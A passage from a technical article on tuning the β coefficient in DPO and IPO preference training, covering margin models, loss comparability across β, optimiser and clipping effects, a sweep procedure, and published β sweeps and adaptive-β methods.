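Above the dead zone, the margin first rises with β and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero, with v = β/τ − 1, gives log v = 1 + 1/v. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the margin peaks at about 0.28/τ when β ≈ 4.6τ. For much larger β, the margin shrinks roughly as log(β/τ)/β, and the common reading holds.

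With a tolerance of 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is at about β = 0.00275. Kruzhilov also ran a denser sweep of 14 β values, and some of its results appear here next to the model's margins. Each measurement comes from the epoch at which that run best separated held-out pairs.

| β | Margin in the model, τ = 0.0006 | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
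| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The model predicts the shape of the curve but not the absolute margins. From β = 0.002 to β = 0.075, the measured means are about a quarter to a third of the predicted values. Kruzhilov fits the curve's height separately and points out that the formula describes one idealised pair, while the validation set has 1,920 pairs with widely spread margins. The policy can still move in the dead zone, where the margin reached 28 at β = 0.001, because random variation between batches can move it even when the average push is weak.

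The fit is also a limited test. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the location of the peak (0.00060) and from the shape of the whole curve (0.00064). Both estimates use the same sweep, so Kruzhilov calls their agreement an internal consistency check.

The tolerance τ also depends on the learning rate η. If a pair stops moving when its movement per step falls below a fixed noise level, τ is that level divided by ηg². Doubling the learning rate would then halve τ, which would halve the β at the peak and double the peak margin. A result on HH-RLHF loosely fits this, but it is weak support because both the model and the dataset are different. At a learning rate five times as high, a 3-billion-parameter model separated held-out pairs better at β = 0.001 than at β = 0.01.

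### A peak without a tolerance

A limited number of steps is enough to produce the same shape. Suppose g stays constant and no tolerance applies. Adding up the small steps gives:

βΔ + e^(βΔ) − 1 = β²K

K is η · g² times the number of steps, the distance the margin would move if the loss had a constant gradient of −1. For K = 100, the final margin is 0.5 at β = 0.01, 4.4 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. It is largest near β = 0.29, where it reaches 6.9. At β = 0.01 the run ends before the margin has moved far, and at β = 1 the margin has nearly stopped moving because the loss has saturated.

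Kruzhilov roughly estimates g at about 250 at the start of training and about 360 later. At those values, reaching the predicted margin of 461 at β = 0.0025 would take several times as many steps as the runs had, so the runs near the peak probably ended before noise could stop them. Kruzhilov allows for this by defining τ as the combined effect of noise, a falling learning rate and the length of training, but the fitted value then describes only one training setup. The peak will not necessarily be at β = 0.00275 in others.

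The sweep supports the common reading that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, but only for β from 0.003 to 0.3. That hundredfold range includes the default of 0.1 in Hugging Face's trainer.

### Losses at different β are not comparable

The sigmoid loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give βΔ = 1 and a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved its margin twice as far.

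Ranking two runs by loss can even reverse their order by margin. A margin of 5 at β = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.474, while a margin of 50 at β = 0.001 gives 0.668. The second loss has barely fallen from its starting value of 0.693, so on a chart the model would seem to have learnt almost nothing.

Kruzhilov found the same problem in full training runs. Two sets of runs on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, used Qwen3-4B and SGD for six epochs, with four seeds each. One had β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, and the other had β = 0.02 and half that learning rate:

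| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| Final KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Prompts with every instruction followed (IFEval, strict) | 78.2% | 79.8% |

From the first epoch onwards, the two runs' validation losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other, while their KL divergences differed by a factor of 2.9 to 4.1. The policy that stayed closer to the reference had a win rate about 14 points higher. A developer comparing only validation losses would have had no reason to prefer either run.

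The losses nearly coincide because the product ηβ is the same in both. The equal product also makes the margins Δ grow at about the same rate at first, so βΔ rises faster at β = 0.02 and that loss falls sooner. Saturation later slows the β = 0.02 runs, and the other runs catch up in βΔ, but with a larger Δ.

On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs at β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 ended with nearly equal losses, 0.583 and 0.585, but their KL divergences differed tenfold. On HH-RLHF, the validation losses did not fully catch up and remained up to 0.03 apart, so runs with the same ηβ can still have different loss curves.

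Margins are a better basis for comparison. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average implicit reward margin, which is β times the average Δ, so dividing the logged value by β gives a number that a developer can compare across runs. Kruzhilov also computes a validation loss with β fixed at 1 for every run and with the reference model left out:

−log σ(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected))

In the HelpSteer3 sweep, this loss was lowest, at about 9.9, where the mean margin was highest, compared with 13.9 at β = 0.0005. Losses this high mean that the policies still gave many rejected responses a far higher total log-probability than the chosen ones, even at a mean margin of 152.

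### The normalised loss

Kruzhilov proposes removing the multiplier from the loss itself. The normalised loss subtracts the starting value from the sigmoid loss and divides by β:

(−log σ(βΔ) − log 2)/β = (1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2)

Subtracting a constant from the loss and dividing it by a positive number do not change which policy minimises it. The gradient with respect to the margin becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. β still determines where the loss saturates, but it no longer affects the size of the first step.

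Dividing the loss by β makes its gradient 1/β times as large, so the learning rate has to fall to compensate:

learning rate for the normalised loss = β × learning rate for the sigmoid loss

For example, a sigmoid run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a normalised run with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Under SGD, the two runs take the same steps apart from numerical error. Kruzhilov compared them on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of seeds. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates were 54.7% for the sigmoid loss and 55.5% for the normalised loss. None of the reported benchmark differences was statistically significant.

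Under the same rule, both sigmoid runs in the UltraFeedback comparison correspond to a normalised learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so in normalised terms they differ only in β. When Kruzhilov trained with the normalised loss at these settings for three epochs, the two runs were easy to tell apart, with final training losses of −17.5 and −9.0.

Under the stopping model, the normalised loss has no peak, and the final margin is proportional to 1/β at a fixed learning rate. In a short run, lowering β will increase the margin by less than this, because the gradient in the usual direction is at most one half, which limits how far the margin can move.

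Normalising the loss makes its values comparable across β, as Kruzhilov says, but only when βΔ is small. The loss is then close to −Δ/2 for any β. At a margin Δ of 5, it is −2.2 for β = 0.1 and −2.5 for β = 0.01. At a margin of 50, the values are −6.9 and −21.9, because the loss cannot fall below −(log 2)/β, which is −6.9 at β = 0.1. The margin is therefore safer to compare across β.

### How much AdamW and gradient clipping hide

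Most developers do not train language models with plain SGD, and Hugging Face's trainer defaults to AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. Adam divides each update by the gradient's recent size, so the factor β cancels unless the gradients are so small that ε, a constant that prevents division by zero, matters.

Kruzhilov estimated the β at which ε, at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, would halve the step. At the start of training it was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, on HH-RLHF. Both thresholds fell as the gradients grew. For β between 0.01 and 0.2, AdamW therefore removes the multiplier almost completely.

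The AdamW runs match this estimate. On UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B stayed close to the reference model at β = 10⁻⁶ and below, but clearly learnt at β = 10⁻³. There is still a dead zone, but only at values of β far below those normally used.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), who compared eight preference losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They write that two related losses without a reference model push the chosen and rejected responses apart aggressively as β approaches zero. In their formulas, β multiplies the gradient, so under SGD the push would vanish. But they trained with Adam, which cancels that factor. They also tuned β and the learning rate together, and their best DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used a β of only 0.003.

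Adam cancels only a scale factor shared by all gradients, so β still affects which pairs contribute most to training. Loss values at different β are not comparable under any optimiser, because the loss is a function of βΔ regardless of how the policy was trained.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, can hide β's effect on step size even under SGD. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, the initial gradient had a length of about 0.33 at β = 0.0025 and 9.1 at β = 0.075, about 28 times as long. With a limit of 1.0, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, the second gradient would shrink to 1.0, only about 3 times as long as the first. Runs with β above about 0.008 would all start with steps of the same length. Hugging Face logs the gradient's length before clipping, so the logged lengths would still differ by a factor of about 28.

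Kruzhilov adds that clipping can worsen the suppression at tiny β under Adam by shrinking gradients toward ε. A limit of 1.0 would rarely do this, since the gradient in the UltraFeedback run at β = 10⁻⁶ was initially only about 0.00009 long.

The evidence is also limited because Kruzhilov tested only models with about 3 or 4 billion parameters and used LoRA in every run. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, 33 million for Qwen3-4B. Training all the weights would change g, and with it the β at which a run stalls. The points at β = 0.2 and 0.3 come from one seed each. The location of the peak is specific to this setup, but the first-step gradient and the loss comparison follow from algebra and should hold for any model.

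### Three scalings of the IPO loss

For IPO, the effect of β on the step depends on how the loss is implemented. The standard form, that form multiplied by β, and (βΔ − 1/2)² all have the same target margin, but their initial gradients with respect to Δ are −1/β, −1 and −β, respectively.

The earlier calculation for a single pair shows what this does to a run of fixed length. Each form is the squared distance from the target multiplied by a constant c, which is 1, β or β². The margin at the end of the run is:

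Δ = (1/(2β)) · (1 − e^(−2cK))

With K = 100 again, the final margins are:

| β | Target margin | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | β(Δ − 1/(2β))² | (βΔ − 1/2)² | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 500 | 91 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With the standard form, each step closes the same fraction of the distance to the target at every β, so a smaller β moves the policy further, as in the common reading. With the form multiplied by β, the margin levels off near K as β falls, because the gradient starts at −1 no matter how far away the target is. With (βΔ − 1/2)², the margin rises and then falls as β decreases, as it does under the sigmoid loss. Two developers using different forms could both report "IPO, β = 0.001" at the same learning rate and end up with margins of 500 and 0.1.

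Under SGD, the standard form needs a learning rate small enough to keep the steps from overshooting the target. Each step closes a fraction 2ηg² of the distance, and training diverges if this fraction exceeds 2. With g at about 250, the learning rate would have to stay below roughly 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ at every β. Kruzhilov's rate for the sigmoid loss, 2 × 10⁻⁴, would send the margin to 25 times its target in one step. This is a rough estimate for a single pair, but it shows that a learning rate tuned for the sigmoid loss may not be safe for IPO.

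IPO losses are no easier to compare across β. In the standard form, the loss starts at 1/(4β²), which is 25 at β = 0.1 and 2,500 at β = 0.01. If judges prefer one response with probability 0.8, the lowest possible average loss for the pair is 16 at β = 0.1, so a loss that drops only from 25 to 16 may already be at its minimum. In the form (βΔ − 1/2)², the loss starts at 0.25 for every β and depends only on βΔ, so runs with different β can have the same loss but different margins, as with the sigmoid loss.

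You can identify the scaling in an unfamiliar codebase from the first logged loss. At β = 0.1, this loss is 25 for the standard form, 2.5 for the form multiplied by β, and 0.25 for (βΔ − 1/2)².

AdamW cancels most of the difference between the three forms, because each is a constant multiple of the others. Clipping restores some of the difference because it is applied before AdamW rescales the gradient. With g at about 250 and β = 0.1, the initial gradient has a length of about 2,500 in the standard form, 250 in the form multiplied by β and 25 in the last form. A clipping limit of 1.0 initially shortens all three to the same length. As the margins approach their targets, the gradient drops below the limit much sooner in the last form. In the standard form, clipping continues until the batch is very close to its targets, so a batch near its targets can have a clipped gradient of the same length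 as one far from them.

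## Choosing a value of beta

The best β depends on the loss, response length, learning rate and data. Published values for the sigmoid loss alone range from 0.003 to 5, so a value copied from another project is only a starting point for a search.

### A procedure

1. Write down the exact form of the loss and whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities, since both change the scale of β.
2. Choose values of β that differ by a constant factor of about three. For the sigmoid loss with summed log-ratios, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 are a reasonable first grid. With averaged log-ratios, multiply these by the typical response length in tokens. For the standard IPO loss, divide them by four.
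3. Try at least three learning rates at each β. With AdamW, the same three can serve for every β. With plain SGD, the learning rate for the sigmoid loss has to rise as β falls.
4. Train every combination for about 30% of the planned steps, keeping the learning-rate schedule of the full run. Sample responses to held-out prompts, drop the weakest combinations and finish the others.
5. Score the finished models on the quality of their responses, and estimate the KL divergence from samples of the same kind. If several models are equally good within the noise, take the one with the lowest KL divergence.
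6. If the winner lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid in that direction. Then repeat the winning run with another random seed.

It makes sense to space the candidate values of β by equal ratios, because halving β doubles the margin that minimises the expected sigmoid loss for a given preference probability, whether β goes from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.02 to 0.01. An evenly spaced grid of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would miss the low values that performed best in most of the chat sweeps described below.

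Five values of β and three learning rates make 15 combinations. If ten of the runs stop at the 30% mark and five run to the end, the search uses as much compute as eight full runs.

### Early sweeps of the sigmoid loss

The sweeps of 2023 and 2024 used models that are now old, but they show what goes wrong at each end of the range.

Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO on their film-review task with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Their comparison with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and with simpler baselines took 22 runs in all. Every 100 steps they measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference, and they plotted reward against divergence. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward, the sentiment classifier's score.

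Such a plot shows how much reward a developer gets for a given amount of movement. It doesn't identify a best β, because the developer still has to decide how much movement is acceptable. On Reddit summaries, where no true reward was available, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues note that they had not meaningfully tuned β there, so the result isn't evidence for any particular value.

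Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, searched lower values. They trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other Tülu 2 7B, for three epochs on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability:

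| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, pairs ranked correctly | Tülu 2, win rate | Tülu 2, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 44% | 8.5% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 50% | 9.4% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51% | 10.0% | 48% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54% | 10.5% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 61% | 7.9% | 61% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70% | degenerate text | 68% |

Lowering β from 0.1 helped both models until the constraint became too weak. Mistral scored practically the same at its two best values, 0.01 and 0.02, while Tülu 2 did best at 0.02. The safe range below the optimum was narrow. Tülu 2 fell below its starting score at 0.01 and stopped producing usable text at 0.005.

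Ranking accuracy kept rising throughout. Tülu 2 ranked the most held-out pairs correctly at β = 0.005, although its own responses degenerated at that setting. A developer who chose β by ranking accuracy would have picked the worst model. Liu and colleagues also found that a smaller β gave more tokens probabilities very different from the reference model's, which they think makes the model unstable.

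In machine translation the useful range was much higher. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, trained BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. The model generated eight translations of each Chinese sentence. The researchers ranked them by their average similarity to one another under BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and formed preference pairs from the ranking. They then tested Chinese-to-English translation with BLEURT and two other measures, BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and COMET, another learned measure:

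| β | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

At β = 0.1, BLEURT rose by four points, but the other two measures fell sharply and Yang, Chen and colleagues saw repetitive translations. BLEURT had also supplied the preferences, so the policy had learnt to score well on the training signal while its translations got worse. A developer who looked only at BLEURT would have chosen 0.3. The researchers used 0.7, the lowest tested value at which no measure fell below its starting point, for nearly all their main results. Developers should therefore also evaluate the result with measures that were not used to label the pairs.

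### A sweep over five model sizes

The most thorough recent search is by Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset released with Olmo 3. They used the standard sigmoid loss and AdamW, and each run lasted one epoch, or 2,031 steps of 128 pairs.

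The researchers trained every model with the same nine combinations of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) and learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶), and tried more combinations for some models, depending on their results. They scored the models on four chat benchmarks, in which another language model judges the responses, and seven static benchmarks with fixed correct answers.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting in a grid of 16 led the worst by about 295 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. That gap is larger than DPO's 176-point improvement over the starting model, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was at the start.

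The researchers then repeated the nine combinations with UltraFeedback as the preference data. The winners on the average of all 11 benchmarks were:

| Model size | Dolci: β | Dolci: learning rate | UltraFeedback: β | UltraFeedback: learning rate | Regret of the Dolci setting on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7B | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
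| 4B | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.67 |
| 8B | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 14B | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

A regret of 0 means the setting was the best of the nine, and 1 means it was the worst. For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other.

These optima are only approximate, because each setting was trained with one seed and the winning β was always the lowest or highest in the grid. The true optimum may lie outside the grid. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003, well below this range, worked best for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The UltraFeedback runs were less than a quarter as long, at about 469 steps. That could by itself favour a higher learning rate, but it does not obviously explain why a higher β did better, since a higher β restrains the policy more.

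Validation loss was a poor guide to the best setting. Choosing the run with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.53 over all 11 benchmarks, about halfway between the best and worst settings. On the chat benchmarks, it led to the worst setting for the smallest model. This is partly because losses at different β are not comparable. But even when Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates at the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and good scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size. The share of training pairs with a positive margin, which most trainers log as reward accuracy, was an excellent guide for the two smallest models but useless for the other three.

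The best settings also depend on the kind of quality a developer wants. The 8-billion-parameter model did best on the chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and on the static ones with 4 × 10⁻⁶, ten times as high, both at β = 0.01. Results on the chat benchmarks agreed with one another far better than results on the static ones did. Two judge models also ranked the settings almost identically for every model except the smallest, where their rankings had a correlation of −0.27.

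Tuning on a small model to save money is therefore risky. The 4-billion-parameter model did as badly as possible with the setting that was best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A short run of the target model was a better predictor. After 600 steps, about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, and at 4 billion parameters the setting that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end.

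The length of training can change how much β matters. *GroupDPO* (2026) tested larger values on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a variant of DPO that uses groups of eight responses to a prompt instead of pairs. Some runs added a supervised term, which directly raises the probability of good responses. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| β | Supervised term | Earlier checkpoint | After 1,139 steps |
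|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 38.2 (step 200) | 0.0 |
| 2 | yes | 50.6 (step 500) | 46.5 |
| 5 | yes | 50.7 (step 600) | 47.2 |
| 10 | yes | 51.2 (step 600) | 50.4 |
| 15 | yes | 51.1 (step 1,100) | 49.6 |

With the supervised term, all four values of β gave nearly the same score at the earlier checkpoint. By the end, the runs at β = 2 and 5 had lost about four points, while those at 10 and 15 had lost one or two. In the last row, 39 more steps changed the average by 1.5 points, which suggests how noisy the scores are. A low β was harmless as long as training stopped early enough. Without the supervised term, the model at β = 2 solved no problems by the end.

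### Why published values differ so widely

Most open recipes use a β of either 0.1 or 5. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the Tülu 2 models, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) both used 0.1 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after practitioners had found suitable data and learned that the method needs surprisingly low learning rates.

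*Tulu 3* (2024) switched to averaged log-ratios and a β of 5. Its developers had compared ordinary DPO, SimPO and averaged DPO on an early version of the model, and only averaged DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. The OLMo 2 models adopted the same loss and β. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) lists the released recipe for the 1-billion-parameter model as averaged DPO with β = 5 and a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and β for the 7-billion-parameter model. *WildTrace* (2026) also set β to 5 when training the Olmo 3 7B model on Dolci-Instruct-DPO.

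Most of the fiftyfold difference between 0.1 and 5 comes from the length convention. Dividing an averaged β by the response length gives the summed β with roughly the same effect:

| Recipe | Log-ratios | β | Learning rate | Summed β for 300-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Tülu 2) | summed | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | summed | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
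| *Tulu 3* | averaged | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.017 |
| OLMo 2 1B | averaged | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.017 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, 8B on Dolci | summed | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |

The two common values, 0.1 with summing and 5 with averaging, are equivalent only for responses of about 50 tokens. Chat responses are usually longer, so a β of 5 with averaging is usually the weaker constraint. For 300-token responses, it corresponds to a summed β of 0.017, close to the best values that Liu and colleagues found. On Dolci data, WildTrace used a β of 5 and Mahadik and colleagues used 0.01. These values differ by a factor of 500, but they would have about the same effect on 500-token responses if WildTrace uses averaging, as OLMo 2 does.

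Response length may also partly explain why β differs between tasks that use the same convention. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) used a summed β of 0.5 for short Reddit summaries and 0.05 for dialogue. The high β in the translation experiments fits this pattern, since the model translated one sentence at a time. A β of 0.7 for 30 tokens limits the change per token about as much as 0.07 does for 300.

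Habit explains some of the rest. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) searched three learning rates and three batch sizes for averaged DPO but kept β at 5. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* used a β of 0.1 for most of its DPO variants because the original DPO work had. It made an exception for SimPO, which averages, because performance collapsed with a β of 0.1 and three epochs of training. By contrast, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), whose approach to preference data Olmo 3 adopted, swept both β and the learning rate for its averaged loss. A β found by such a search is better evidence of what works than one copied from earlier work.

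### Varying β from batch to batch

If the best β depends on the data, a single value may not suit every pair in a mixed dataset. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The two responses in each original pair are fairly similar. The researchers also made a dataset with larger differences by replacing each rejected response with one from a small fine-tuned model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher β helped on the pairs with larger differences.

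Their method, β-DPO, therefore sets a new β for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ · (1 + α · (M − M₀))

β₀ is the starting value, usually 0.1. M is the average of β₀Δ over the batch, M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose M is 0.4 above the running average gets a β of 0.12. The method also drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs whose β₀Δ is far from the running average, since Wu and colleagues regard these as either uninformative or mislabelled.

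GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the chosen responses in the dialogue data:

| Model size | DPO, β = 0.1 | Changing β only | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 26.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 2.8B | 51.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% | 57.1% |

The 1.4-billion-parameter model improved from 42.8% to 48.7% with both changes. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 8B model from 40.4% to 43.4%. It also raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 21.0% to 23.6%, but that model's unadjusted win rate fell from 21.6% to 20.4%.

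Applying the same formula to each pair separately lowered the win rate. On a mixture with 40% large-difference pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO, 34.9% for the batch rule and 16.8% for the pair rule. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers, which get extreme values of β.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* also criticises the batch rule, because all pairs in a mixed batch share one compromise value, the filter discards data that may be useful, and β can become negative. With a negative β, the loss would push margins down instead of up. With α = 0.5, this happens if M falls more than 2 below the running average, which at β₀ = 0.1 means an average margin more than 20 below usual. The paper somewhat overstates this danger because it writes the rule with Δ in place of β₀Δ, so that a drop of just over 2 in the average margin would be enough.

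The results on Dolci also count against the rule that larger differences need a higher β. According to Lambert, Olmo 3's developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, a very large difference in quality. Mahadik and colleagues found that the lowest β performed best on this data at every model size. The two studies used different models and response lengths, so their results do not clearly conflict.

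### Varying β from pair to pair

Lee and colleagues proposed ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair by asking whether a slightly different β would separate its two responses better. Training a model at each neighbouring value would be far too expensive, so the method estimates what those models would do. It takes the scores that the policy and the reference give to every possible next token, before a formula turns them into probabilities:

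- For a slightly lower β, β/(1 + ε), it uses (1 + ε) · policy scores − ε · reference scores.
- For a slightly higher β, β/(1 − ε), it uses (1 − ε) · policy scores + ε · reference scores.

If the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities grows as β falls, the method uses the lower β for that pair in that step. If the gap grows as β rises, it uses the higher one. Otherwise β stays the same. The average of these β values over the batch becomes the β for the next step. The method needs no extra passes through either model, because DPO already computes the scores it uses.

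For small ε, the method lowers β if the margin Δ exceeds the difference between the KL divergences summed over the tokens of each response. When the two sums are similar, it lowers β if Δ is positive and raises it if Δ is negative. Training makes most margins positive, so β will tend to fall over a run. With ε = 0.01, if 70% of pairs lower β at every step and 30% raise it, β drops from 0.1 to about 0.02 in 400 steps. Some of the method's gain could therefore come from the falling β rather than from treating pairs differently. A run that lowers β on the same schedule for all pairs would separate the two explanations.

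Lee and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback prompts and compared ε-DPO with published results for other methods. Besides β-DPO and SimPO, these included TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. For Llama 3 8B the win rates were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | not reported |
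| TR-DPO, two versions | 42.8% and 43.5% | 47.2% and 46.8% | 32.4% and 34.7% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

For Mistral 7B, ε-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 26.8% to 35.6%, but SimPO did better on the unadjusted rate and on Arena-Hard. Such comparisons are less reliable when the baselines come from other papers. Wu and colleagues report 21.0% for ordinary DPO on a Mistral 7B model in what they describe as the same setup, almost six points below the 26.8% that Lee and colleagues use. That difference is more than twice β-DPO's gain on the model.

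In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data with β at 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and plotted win rate against KL divergence. The best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model, and TR-DPO needed a larger KL divergence to reach a similar win rate.

β-DPO and ε-DPO change β in opposite directions. β-DPO lowers it when margins are small, while ε-DPO tends to raise it for such pairs. Both aim to learn more from difficult pairs, but they rely on different effects of β. A lower β sets a more distant optimum, while a higher β gives a pair with a small margin a larger share of its batch's update. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why β-DPO's formula failed for individual pairs, since it gave confusing pairs the smallest gradients.

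### Using a reward model to weight pairs

Margin-adaptive DPO keeps β fixed and changes the weight of each pair's loss. A developer first trains a separate reward model on the same preferences. If h is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, the pair's loss becomes:

−w · log σ(βΔ), where w = σ(c · h)/σ(h)

The factor c is above 1 when |h| is small, equal to 1 when |h| is at a threshold τ, and below 1 when |h| is large. When h is below −τ, meaning that the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, w is 1, which prevents extreme weights.

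If the dataset contains many judgements of a pair and the difference h is below the threshold τ, the loss is lowest at βΔ = c · h. The pair then behaves as if β were β/c, so with c = 4, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.025. *Margin Adaptive DPO* states this result for all pairs, but it fails when h is above τ because w is capped. With τ = 7, h = 8 and c = 0.5, the best value of βΔ is 7.98 instead of the intended 4, so the method hardly limits βΔ for such a pair.

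With one label per pair, the weights instead reduce the influence of close pairs whose label conflicts with the reward model's ranking. At c = 4, a pair with h = 0.5 gets a weight of 1.41, and a pair with h = −0.5 gets 0.32. Some of the method's benefit may come from filtering out wrong labels rather than from the choice of β.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA to summarise Reddit posts. The baselines used the best β from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A language model judged 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Margin-adaptive DPO had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 31 to 35 points against ordinary DPO, 65 to 68 against IPO and 2 to 11 against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature.

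Nearly all of the gain came from boosting close pairs. With only that part of the method, the net win rate over the untrained model was 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for ordinary DPO and 48 to 52 with only the restraint on easy pairs. However, these results come from a single task and model, and the method had extra settings to tune and a reward model to learn from.

### Separate coefficients for the policy and the reference

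β normally multiplies the log-probabilities of both models. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, proposes giving the reference its own coefficient, γ:

loss = −log σ(β · [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] − γ · [log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)])

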